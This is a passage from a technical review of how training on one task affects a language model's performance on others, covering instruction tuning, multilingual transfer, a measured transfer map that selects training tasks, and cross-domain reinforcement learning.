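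In both collections, scores rose up to the chosen number of tasks and then fell. Wang and colleagues saw no decline up to 757 tasks, but they added tasks at random. Lee and colleagues added them in order of similarity to a single target, so each new task was less similar to the target than the one before.

The method needs instructions that describe the task accurately. Some of T0's instructions are for inverted tasks, such as writing a document that fits a given summary. When the researchers left these in, the simpler version's average fell from 55.7 to 50.7, and its score on StoryCloze, which involves choosing the right ending to a story, fell from 94.1 to 43.3. Instructions also often state the answer format ("Yes or no?"), so the results do not separate similarity of skill from similarity of format. Lee and colleagues tested only one model size and note that unrelated tasks may reduce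 performance less in larger models.

*A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. GPT-2 was 3% more accurate when fine-tuned on a dataset similar to the target than on a dissimilar one. When it was fine-tuned on two dissimilar datasets, replacing one with a dataset similar to the target raised accuracy by 1%.

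### Related languages

Languages offer another test, since linguists have worked out which ones are related. In *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, Ji and Chen (2025) tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on the same instructions translated into up to 52 languages. They began with English, added Chinese, then added the others one at a time in alphabetical order, which gave 52 models. They tested each model on three benchmarks of everyday reasoning.

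For each test language, the study correlated accuracy across the 52 models with the language's total similarity to all the training languages, and separately with the number of training languages. On the story-ending benchmark, similarity measured by genetic relatedness (descent from a common ancestor) gave a correlation of 0.96 for Swahili, compared with 0.56 for the number of languages. For Burmese, the figures were 0.96 and 0.75. Measures based on syntax or sound systems usually added little.

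The evidence for relatedness is weaker than those correlations suggest. Total relatedness can only grow as training languages are added, so it necessarily tracks the number of languages. The total also includes the test language once the model is trained on it. For a language with few relatives among the 52, such as Swahili, the total barely rises until Swahili itself is added, and then it jumps. The high correlation may therefore mostly reflect the benefit of training on Swahili, not on its relatives. Leaving the test language out of the total would show whether it does.

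The pattern had clear exceptions. In Tamil, accuracy on one benchmark fell as the number of languages increased (a correlation of −0.80) and as relatedness increased (−0.84). In Russian, relatedness correlated strongly with accuracy on one benchmark (0.87) but had almost no correlation with it on another (−0.05).

### When resemblance misleads

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, found several cases in which resemblance was a poor guide. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on one dataset at a time using LoRA and 10,000 examples, and tested each version on ten targets. These are some of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

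| Fine-tuned on | Content | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 9.8 |
| MetaMath | Mathematics problems with worked solutions | 45.0 |
| Magicoder | Programming | 19.2 |
| Flipkart | Customer reviews to sort by sentiment | 14.6 |
| Goat | Arithmetic with large numbers | 13.4 |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | 9.3 |

The researchers measured how similar the datasets were in meaning and style. MNLI was very close to MetaMath on these measures but gave no gain on word problems, while Flipkart was very different in style but added 4.8 points. Programming data added 9.4 points, far more than the 3.6 from Goat, even though Goat is a mathematics dataset.

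Krishna and colleagues attribute the last difference to length. Goat's answers are short, while word problems and programming tasks both need several written steps. This is a fair argument against judging similarity by subject or by how the text looks. It is a weaker argument against the claim that similarity predicts transfer, because length is part of the answer format and MetaMath, the source most like GSM8K, was by far the best.

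The balance of correct answers in the source data also affected transfer. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive, and training on them raised the score for sorting film reviews from 51.5 to 77.2. After the Flipkart data was rebalanced so that half the reviews were negative, the score reached only 57.8. The task, subject and instruction were the same in both cases, so a similarity score based on any of them would not reflect the difference.

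On Flipkart itself, a habit of giving one label can look much like transfer. Training on film reviews raised the Flipkart score from 63.6 to 85.6, and training on toxic comments raised it to 83.9, but always answering "positive" would score about 81. Training on MNLI lowered the score to 5.9, and always answering "neutral", which is also an MNLI label, would score about 5. Some of the surprising transfer in this study may therefore be weak evidence of what the model learned from the source.

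The evidence so far suggests that measuring similarity inside the model does not avoid such problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, sorted an instruction dataset into 38 tasks by the verb in the instruction, such as "edit" or "describe", and fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. For every pair of tasks, they compared the gradients, which are the directions in which training on each task would change the weights. The correlation between this similarity and the loss after training on both tasks was below 0.2. They used the loss itself rather than the improvement in loss, so differences in difficulty between tasks may have hidden part of the link.

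In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) identified the parts of a network that matter most for a task by estimating how much performance would drop if each connection received corrupted input. They compared sentiment classification, question answering and translation in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Different kinds of tasks often relied on some of the same parts, but this overlap did not lead to transfer, and fine-tuning on one task could harm another that overlapped heavily with it. A plausible reason is that tasks interfere with each other when they use the same parts in different ways. Overlap would then indicate that two tasks affect each other, but not whether the effect is good or bad.

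### The same task or the same language?

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) directly compared two kinds of similarity. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks, each in the same 11 languages, and nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each run, they fine-tuned a model on at most 300 examples from one benchmark in one language, then tested it on all 44 combinations of benchmark and language. No test question appeared in the training data in any language.

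| Source compared with target | Average change (points) | Share of targets that improved | Share that lost a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different language | +1.25 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Different task, same language | +0.81 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Different task, different language | +0.78 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

Data from the same task helped more than data in the same language. When the tasks differed, matching the language added almost nothing. The researchers advise developers to look first for data on the same task, even if it is in another language.

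Their breakdown by target makes that advice look less general.

| Target | What it tests | Same task, different language | Different task, same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | +0.41 | +0.03 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a likely continuation | −0.03 | +0.52 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +3.91 | −0.10 |
| Global-MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | +0.69 | +2.78 |

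Training on the same task was better for two targets and worse for the other two. Its average is higher only because of TruthfulQA, and would be +0.36 without it. TruthfulQA was also the only benchmark on which the models trained to write out the question and the full answer instead of a letter, which may have made its effects larger. For Global-MMLU, training on any of the other three tasks was better than training on Global-MMLU in another language.

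Within a task, languages with similar syntax transferred better to each other. Syntactic distance had a correlation of −0.605 with transfer, stronger than any other distance measure tested. But the target language alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in same-task transfer, and the source language for about 9%. Spanish gained a lot from nearly every source, while Bengali gained little from any. The correlation may partly arise because most of the 11 languages are European, so a language such as Spanish, which is easy to improve, is also close to many of the sources.

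### Why one score cannot cover both directions

Cosine similarity gives a pair of tasks the same score in both directions, but transfer often differs by direction. Krishna and colleagues found that training on programming raised the mathematics score by 9.4 points, while training on mathematics lowered the programming score by 1.05 points. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that training on ARC-Challenge raised the Global-MMLU score by 3.09 points, while training on Global-MMLU raised the ARC-Challenge score by 0.14 points. Bengali was the best source language for Hindi, but Hindi was only the third-best source for Bengali, after English and Chinese.

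A prediction based only on a symmetric score has to be the same number, p, in both directions. If the true effects are a and b, then:

the larger of |a − p| and |b − p| is at least |a − b| / 2

For programming and mathematics, the best possible p is about 4.2, which is off by 5.2 points in each direction and predicts a gain in the direction where there was a loss. A more accurate symmetric score would not help, because any symmetric score gives the same prediction in both directions.

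A developer with a single target could still get a good ranking from such a score, since only one direction matters in that case. The trouble starts when the same score has to serve several targets. Three of the average results from Dymkiewicz and colleagues illustrate this:

- For ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag was a better source than TruthfulQA (+0.36 against −0.43).
- For TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge was a better source than HellaSwag (−0.01 against −0.15).
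- For HellaSwag, TruthfulQA was a better source than ARC-Challenge (+1.24 against +0.24).

No symmetric score can rank all of these correctly. It would have to put ARC and HellaSwag closer than ARC and TruthfulQA, ARC and TruthfulQA closer than HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, and HellaSwag and TruthfulQA closer than ARC and HellaSwag, which would make ARC and HellaSwag closer than themselves. The difference for TruthfulQA is small enough to be noise, so this is more an illustration than a firm finding.

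Transfer can be asymmetric when one task contains another. Long division requires subtraction, so practising it gives practice at subtraction, but practising subtraction does not teach long division. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, accounts for this by measuring the distance from a source task to a target task using only mismatches in the parts of the network that matter for the target. If subtraction depended on parts 1 and 2 and long division on parts 1, 2 and 3, the distance from division to subtraction could be zero, but the distance from subtraction to division would not be.

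Vu and colleagues left asymmetric measures to future work. A directed distance removes the limit on accuracy, but it still measures only what a source fails to cover. A source can cover everything the target needs and still do harm, for example by teaching the model to give short answers. To represent such harm, a score must be able to go negative as well as be directed, and so far the surest way to get one is to measure transfer itself. Siboni and Rostami did this and found that transfer differed by direction in 14 of 28 task pairs on one model. Choosing sources from these measurements worked better than choosing them by similarity.

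## A measured map of which tasks help and which hurt

Suppose a hospital wants a model that answers questions about its own research papers. Another model can turn the papers into different kinds of exercises, such as definitions, multiple-choice questions and explanations, but the budget covers only a few thousand exercises. Common advice is to train on every kind, or on the kinds most similar to the questions staff will ask. In one experiment, Siboni and Rostami compared both approaches with a third, which is to measure how much each kind of exercise helps and choose accordingly.

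Earlier experiments had shown that training on one task can help a second task even when training on the second hurts the first. *TaskWeb* (Kim, Asai and colleagues, 2023) measured about 25,000 transfers between 22 language tasks. The two tasks helped each other or hurt each other in only 97 of 210 pairs. But each task came from its own dataset, so the tasks also differed in subject and style, which can matter more than the type of task. *DataProphet* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on a dataset about reading text in images, and the model's score rose by 17.9% on another dataset of that type and by 21.7% on one of a different type. Siboni and Rostami reduced these differences in subject and style by generating every task from the same papers.

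### Eight tasks from one set of papers

Siboni and Rostami used 110 papers on motor control and its disorders from one German research consortium, the 88 oldest for training and the 22 newest for testing. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write eight types of questions and answers.

| Task | What the model has to do | Average answer (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap filling | Supply a missing word or phrase | 1 |
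| Single-answer multiple choice | Pick the correct option | 8 |
| Multiple-answer multiple choice | Pick all the correct options | 25 |
| Matching | Pair terms with definitions | 8 |
| Definitions | Define a term | 32 |
| Causal explanations | Explain a cause or mechanism | 18 |
| Multi-hop questions | Combine two pieces of evidence | 35 |
| Critiques | Judge whether a method is valid | 37 |

The main targets were causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques. Before fine-tuning, the two largest models scored below 22% on these, compared with about 79% on single-answer multiple choice.

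Siboni and Rostami fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 6,000 examples, divided equally among the source tasks, so a model with seven sources trained on about 857 examples of each. None of the examples came from the target task. Each target had seven possible sources, which can form 127 different mixtures, and Siboni and Rostami trained models on 53 of them.

They did this with Qwen3-32B and with Mistral-24B, a model from another company. They also repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B on 951 abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. They did smaller sets of runs on four more Qwen3 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. There were 751 runs in total, including later tests of the predictions.

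### What a coefficient means

Siboni and Rostami summarised the runs for each target with an additive model:

accuracy on the target = μ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₇z₇ + error

Each z is 1 if the mixture includes that source and 0 if it does not, and μ is a constant. The coefficient β₁ is the change in accuracy from adding source 1 while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Adding a source leaves fewer examples from the others, so β₁ includes both the effect of that reduction and what the model learns from source 1. Siboni and Rostami call the full set of effects, for every source and target, a transfer map.

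The method builds on *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (Li, Nguyen and Zhang, 2023). They fitted a similar model to runs on random sets of tasks and used it to predict the results for untried sets. The number of possible sets doubles with every new task, but the number of runs they needed grew only slightly faster than the number of tasks. They trained on the target task alongside its sources, whereas Siboni and Rostami left the target out of training so that its score would reflect only transfer.

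### Why a rising average does not justify adding every task

Suppose three sources, A, B and C, have effects of +5, +4 and −6 points on a target, and μ is 20%. The additive model then gives these accuracies:

| Number of sources | Accuracy of each mixture | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 25%, B: 24%, C: 14% | 21% |
| 2 | A and B: 29%, A and C: 19%, B and C: 18% | 22% |
| 3 | All: 23% | 23% |

Dropping C from the full mixture of three sources raises accuracy from 23% to 29%. A graph of average accuracy against the number of sources would not show this, because the average rises by 1 point with each source added.

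Siboni and Rostami also prove that such data cannot reveal a separate benefit from the number of sources. In the example, if we add a bonus of 1 point per source to the model and lower the individual effects to +4, +3 and −7, every prediction stays the same. For A and B together, the old version adds 5 + 4 = 9 points, and the new one adds 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. This works for any bonus because the number of sources in a mixture is the sum of the z's. So if each source may have its own effect, "more sources help" and "the average source helps" are the same claim.

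The rising curves for FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions are therefore good evidence that the average added task helped, but not that every task did or that variety itself was the cause. The proof does not rule out a benefit from variety, since a model that includes one would fit the same data equally well.

Because of this ambiguity, Siboni and Rostami report each effect relative to the average effect of the sources on the same target. The effects in the example would become +4, +3 and −7.

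### Definitions help multi-hop questions, but not the reverse

These are the effects on the three main targets for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points relative to an average source. The last row gives the average source's own effect, which we can add to any other row to get the total change from including that source.

| Source | Multi-hop questions | Causal explanations | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
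| Definitions | +5.3 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| Causal explanations | +2.6 | | +3.1 |
| Multi-hop questions | | +10.7 | −3.9 |
| Critiques | −9.7 | −2.4 | |
| Gap filling | +1.3 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Matching | +0.8 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| Single-answer multiple choice | 0.0 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Multiple-answer multiple choice | −0.1 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| *Average source* | −0.2 | +2.4 | +0.4 |

Training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points more than training on an average source task did. Training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points relative to an average source task, and by 1.9 points in absolute terms. The effects in the two directions differed by more than the estimated uncertainty in about half of the 28 task pairs on each model. They had clearly opposite signs in three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral-24B.

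A negative number in the table means that a source is worse than average for that task, which does not always mean that it lowers accuracy. Critiques are 2.4 points worse than an average source for causal explanations, but an average source adds 2.4 points there, so adding critiques makes almost no difference. These two tasks are one of the three opposite-sign pairs on Qwen3-32B. In each of the other two pairs, one task does lower accuracy on the other.

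Training on critiques hurt performance on multi-hop questions, the largest negative effect measured, and the drop was almost the same on Mistral-24B (−9.6 points). The cause is unknown, but answer length does not seem to explain it, since definitions and critiques have answers of similar length but opposite effects on multi-hop questions. Across all sources and targets on Qwen3-32B, answer length had almost no correlation with the effects.

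### Which sources matter more than how many

To compare the two explanations, Siboni and Rostami predicted each mixture's accuracy using models fitted to the other mixtures. On Qwen3-32B, which sources a mixture contained explained 77% of the variation in accuracy within each target, while the number of sources alone explained 11%. On Mistral-24B, the figures were 75% and less than 1%. Adding an effect for every pair of sources raised the 77% on Qwen3-32B to 84%, so sources interact, but their separate effects explain most of the predictable variation.

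Using more sources still helped on average for most of the main targets. Accuracy on causal explanations rose from 21.3% with one source to 36.4% with six, but accuracy on definitions fell from 32.0% to 29.0%.

Qwen3-32B scored 32.1% on multi-hop questions after training on six sources, but 22.0% when critiques were added as a seventh. Each of the original six also went from 1,000 examples to 857, but that cut is probably too small to lower accuracy by 10 points, so most of the drop likely comes from the critiques.

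### Predictions made before training

For each target, Siboni and Rostami kept every source with a positive effect in absolute terms and dropped the rest. They recorded how much they expected this selection to improve on the full mixture of seven sources, then trained on each mixture three times, with the examples in a different order each time.

| Model and text | Target | Sources kept | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
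|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, papers | Multi-hop questions | 4 | +9.9 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, papers | Critiques | 4 | +3.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, papers | Causal explanations | 4 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Mistral-24B, papers | Multi-hop questions | 3 | +14.9 | +13.8 |
| Mistral-24B, papers | Critiques | 6 | +5.0 | +8.6 |
| Mistral-24B, papers | Causal explanations | 5 | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, abstracts | Multi-hop questions | 5 | +2.7 | +3.1 |
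| Qwen3-32B, abstracts | Causal explanations | 3 | +1.2 | −1.0 |

For critiques on the abstracts, the rule kept all seven sources, so there was nothing to test.

Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy was 20% before tuning, 22% after training on all seven sources and 34% after training on the selected mixture. On critiques, the corresponding scores were 7%, 8% and 16%. Dropping the single most harmful source accounted for at least three-quarters of the predicted gain in every multi-hop and critique comparison.

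The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change and 9.3 for predicting from the number of sources. The last method was so inaccurate because every selected mixture has fewer than seven sources. A rule that more sources are better therefore predicts a loss in all eight cases, but six were gains.

The predictions had the wrong sign for causal explanations in two of the three settings, though both losses were small enough to be noise. The largest numerical error was for critiques on Qwen3-32B, where the actual gain was more than twice the prediction. The eight comparisons share models and targets, so they are not independent. Because Siboni and Rostami used the same test questions to fit the map and to check it, the results show that it works for new mixtures but don't show whether it works for new questions.

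### Similarity against measurement

Siboni and Rostami compared the map's mixture with mixtures from other selection methods. One method measured similarity with an embedding model and kept the sources whose question–answer pairs had average vectors closest to the target's. Another, based on a method by Kim and colleagues, kept the sources that had worked best when the model trained on each alone. Both kept the same number of sources as the map's mixture. The table shows how many points the map's mixture gained over each alternative, with one run per mixture.

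| Model and target | All seven sources | Most similar sources | Best sources when tried alone | Single best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, multi-hop | +13.2 | +3.1 | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, critiques | +8.6 | +8.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, explanations | +1.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-24B, multi-hop | +17.2 | +9.7 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Mistral-24B, critiques | +7.8 | +7.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
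| Mistral-24B, explanations | +2.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 | −2.1 |

Choosing sources with the map worked better than choosing them by similarity for multi-hop questions and critiques, and the two methods were close for causal explanations. The pattern was the same when three or five similar sources were kept instead, and the map's lead on multi-hop questions reached 15.9 points when the fifth similar source was critiques. Similarity also missed useful sources. On Mistral-24B, the three sources most similar to multi-hop questions did not include critiques, but they also did not include definitions, the source that helped most.

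Ranking the sources by their separate results worked about as well as the map, so the map's advantage over similarity seems to come simply from measuring effects. Training on only the single best source also gave about the same target accuracy as the map's mixture. It was 0.3 points better on average over the six comparisons, although three of its runs failed a check for faulty output, such as repetitive or cut-off answers. For a developer who cares about only one of these targets, seven short runs might be enough. At this budget, a mixture of several helpful tasks was no better for the target than one well-chosen task, which is evidence against a general benefit from variety.

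These results do not show that similarity never works. All eight tasks come from the same papers, so topic similarity cannot distinguish them well. Siboni and Rostami also compared tasks using questions together with their answers. Lee and colleagues had found that comparing instructions alone worked much better, so a selector based on instructions might have done better here too.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by similarity to a target, then trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each tenth of the ranking. A similarity measure based on gradients predicted the loss on target examples well for all five targets, while similarity between text embeddings had little consistent relation to the loss.

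Even when gradients were used to choose examples, a lower loss did not always mean a higher score. In the closest tenth, examples chosen by text embeddings gave better scores than those chosen by gradients on four of the five targets, despite a much higher loss. Random selection also often matched or beat the similarity methods, especially with larger budgets. The results from Nayak and colleagues therefore support the conclusion that some similarity measures track what the model learns, but none of those tested reliably identifies the best training data.

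### What the scores measure

No person checked the answers. For definitions and the three main targets, a program compared each answer with one written by GPT-5-mini and counted it as correct if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.85, either for the whole answers or averaged over their best-matching sentences.

The 0.8 threshold is fairly strict for ordinary sentences. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), only 17.5% of the sentence pairs in a standard test reach it with this embedding model. But a wrong answer about the same experiment can share most of its words with the right one, so a high similarity does not guarantee that the answer gives the correct cause or identifies the flaw in a method.

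Siboni and Rostami rescored the saved answers in several ways. With thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90, the map's predictions were still better than predicting no change. With no threshold, the average similarity rose in all eight comparisons, including the two where accuracy had fallen.

Other checks suggest that answer format contributed to some gains. Mistral-24B wrote more than one sentence in 94.4% of its critiques after training on all seven sources, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected mixture. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, Mistral-24B's 8.6-point gain on critiques disappeared. This test is weak because it leaves very few answers from the seven-source model, but the original gain may be mostly a change in style. The two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, barely changed under this check. However, Mistral-24B's gain on multi-hop questions shrank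 from 13.8 to 4.8 points under the sentence-matching test alone.

Each source also gets more examples when there are four sources (1,500) than when there are seven (857), so extra practice on the helpful tasks could account for part of the gains. Extra practice cannot easily explain the advantage over choosing similar sources, because training on three similar sources with 2,000 examples each still gave worse results on multi-hop questions and critiques. The passages used for the different tasks overlapped only in part, so some of a task's effect could come from its passages. Separating these factors would require generating every task from the same passages and keeping the number of examples per source constant.

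The order of training also matters, which the additive model ignores. Siboni and Rostami trained Qwen3-4B on definitions and critiques in separate blocks. Putting definitions last gave multi-hop accuracy 9.6 points higher than putting critiques last, and 7.8 points higher than shuffling the same examples together. This suggests that critiques teach the model a habit that later training can partly undo, rather than permanently damaging its ability to combine evidence. But Siboni and Rostami had predicted an order effect for five pairs of sources and found it only in this one. Of the other four results, three were unclear and one showed the opposite effect.

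### Other models and other papers

The effects were similar across models. The maps for Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B correlated at 0.88, and the maps for the four smaller Qwen3 models correlated with the 32B map at 0.76 to 0.92. Mixtures chosen with the 32B map beat training on all seven sources in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models, by 4.4 points on average. Measuring a new map for each model raised the average gain to 6.5 points.

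This fits earlier evidence from pretraining. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same range of datasets. The smaller models used 175 times less computation, but largely the same datasets gave a low loss at both sizes. How closely the results agreed depended on the test text and the size of the small model.

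A developer could therefore measure effects on a small model before training a larger one. Even at 32 billion parameters, the measurement need not take much compute. On Qwen3-32B, a map fitted to 24 randomly chosen runs kept 96% of the full map's gain, and 24 runs take about 22 hours on one GPU.

The results carried over less well to the cancer abstracts. The map for these abstracts correlated at 0.55 with the Qwen3-32B map for the neuroscience papers and at 0.28 with the Mistral-24B map for those papers. In a check where the map was fitted to some of the existing runs and used to choose among the others, the chosen runs were 0.5 points worse than the widest mixture available.

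Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is "a property of the data". The agreement between models supports this, but the disagreement between the two collections is harder to interpret because the abstracts are shorter than full papers, supplied far fewer training examples and had only a tenth as many test questions. Any of these differences could have changed the effects or made the estimates noisier. Critiques were the most harmful source for multi-hop questions in both collections. For now, a developer with a new set of documents should probably measure the effects again.

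### What remains of the case for adding tasks

These results show that a rise in accuracy with the number of tasks is not enough reason to train on all of them. They also show that similarity, at least as measured here, can be a poor substitute for measuring a task's effect on the target. Both conclusions assume that the developer knows the target and has enough test questions to measure accuracy on it.

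Where the average task helps, a developer can reasonably expect a gain from adding a task whose effect is unknown. More varied training also protects performance on tasks other than the target. Across the eight comparisons, models trained on the selected mixtures scored 2.4 points lower on these other tasks than models trained on all seven sources. Training on only the single best source lowered scores by another 2.7 points. Training on all the sources may therefore be better for a model that has to handle many kinds of question, even if one source hurts performance on a particular target.

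Even then, equal shares may not be the best choice. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, started with 309 instruction-tuning tasks and built one mixture for general use. They fine-tuned a separate model on each task and measured how well it predicted the correct answers to every other task. They then gave more weight to tasks related to many others, and less to near-duplicates. Their mixture kept 206 tasks. With 25,000 training examples, it compared with equal shares of all 309 as follows:

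| Model | Average over six benchmarks, equal shares | Average, weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.7 | 48.2 |

The gain on Qwen3.5-9B may reflect harm from the alternatives more than benefit from the weighted mixture. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test where guessing scores about 10%, that model scored 54.9 with the weighted mixture, 23.7 with equal shares and 12.8 with another selection method. The other mixtures probably damaged its ability to answer such questions. The count of 206 tasks also doesn't show how many are best, because Chanda and colleagues chose a setting in advance that would keep about two-thirds of the tasks.

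A large, varied mixture can still be a sensible choice for a general-purpose model, even though some tasks in it hurt others. A large collection may dilute the harm from any one task. Critiques made up a seventh of Siboni and Rostami's full mixture, but one of 309 equally weighted tasks gets only 0.3% of the examples. This dilution could partly explain why instruction tuning on hundreds of tasks improves average scores despite negative transfer between some of them. One could test this by adding a task known to be harmful, such as critiques, to mixtures of 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks and measuring the drop in accuracy on multi-hop questions.

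## Reinforcement learning across several domains

In most of the training described so far, the model learns to reproduce a correct answer supplied by a person or program. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own attempt, a program scores it, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method mainly for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, because a program can check the answers. Experiments on transfer therefore usually compare a few broad domains, whereas instruction-tuning studies compared hundreds of tasks.

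The studies below mostly use a method called GRPO or a close variant. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the problem is so easy that all eight attempts are correct, or so hard that all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The number of problems is therefore a poorer measure of the amount of training than it is in fine-tuning.

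### Mathematics, code and puzzles

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on every combination of mathematics, programming and logic-puzzle data. The mathematics data had 10,000 general problems and 10,000 from CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The other data had 12,000 programming problems and 7,800 logic puzzles, most of them about working out who is lying. The table shows average scores on three mathematics benchmarks, two for code and two for puzzles. The code score in the last row was calculated from the overall average.

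| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
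| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

Training on all three domains gave the best overall average, which the researchers attribute partly to more diverse data. But every test was in a domain this model had been trained on. Its lead over the model trained on puzzles and code comes entirely from mathematics, the domain that was added. Compared with three models each trained on one domain, it scored 2.3 points higher in mathematics, about the same in code and 12.3 points lower on puzzles.

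The scores on domains left out of training are better evidence of transfer. In two of the three cases, the score on the left-out domain was slightly higher after training on two domains than after training on one. The mathematics score was 32.1 after training on puzzles and code, against 29.5 after puzzles alone, and the puzzle score was 25.3 after mathematics and code, against 22.6 after code alone. In the third case, training on both mathematics and puzzles lowered the code score by 22.6 points, although mathematics alone lowered it by only 3.2 and puzzles alone raised it by 3.9. An additive model like the one behind Siboni and Rostami's transfer map would have predicted almost no change.

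Some of these large changes probably reflect answer format more than reasoning. The whole benefit of code training for puzzles came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 0.3 to 31.2. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.5 there before any reinforcement learning, so the base model may mainly have learned to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Similarly, training on CountDown alone cut the base model's code score from 67.5 to 29.6, but the instruction-tuned version's only from 72.9 to 70.5. The prompt template also affected scores after training. An instruction-tuned model trained on puzzles scored 73.2 on a mathematics benchmark with the template used in training, but 1.8 with another common template.

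Training on more varied problems within a domain seemed to limit the damage to other domains. The base model's code score was 60.6 after training on the general mathematics problems alone and 29.6 after CountDown alone, but 64.2 after both. With the two puzzle datasets, it was 56.1 and 68.0 after training on each alone, and 71.4 after both. Li and colleagues suggest that training on a single dataset with a rigid format makes the model overfit to that format. The combined sets also had more data, but more training on two harmful tasks should not by itself have reduced the harm. The pattern was less consistent in the instruction-tuned model, where combining the puzzle datasets helped but combining the mathematics datasets did not.

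Small differences in the main table deserve little weight. Adding puzzles to the mathematics training raised the mathematics average by 2.2 points, but two more correct answers on AIME, a 30-question competition test, would raise it by the same amount.

### Mathematics gains from almost anything

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, made the amounts of data equal, with 5,000 problems in each of four domains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one domain at a time and measured how far accuracy rose between the first and last training steps, in percentage points:

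| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Transfer was strongly asymmetric. Training on logic problems improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, but training on mathematics did little for logic. Training on puzzles raised the science score by 18.5 points, while training on science raised the puzzle score by 2.3.

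Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains this. If pretraining included a lot of mathematics, training on almost any kind of reasoning might bring out that knowledge, whereas the model would have to learn logic and puzzle skills from scratch. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the pretraining data.

The science test, GPQA, is multiple choice with four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model scored only 8% to 11% before training, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic it still scored below 25%, so these gains could simply reflect more usable answers rather than a better grasp of science. The model trained on puzzles reached 29.2%, and the one trained on science reached 36.9%.

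Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry with *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate and check problems. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problems at a time. Training on games raised the algebra score from 23.8 to 45.6, but training on algebra raised the games score only from 8.4 to 9.2. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score to 52.9 and the geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2.

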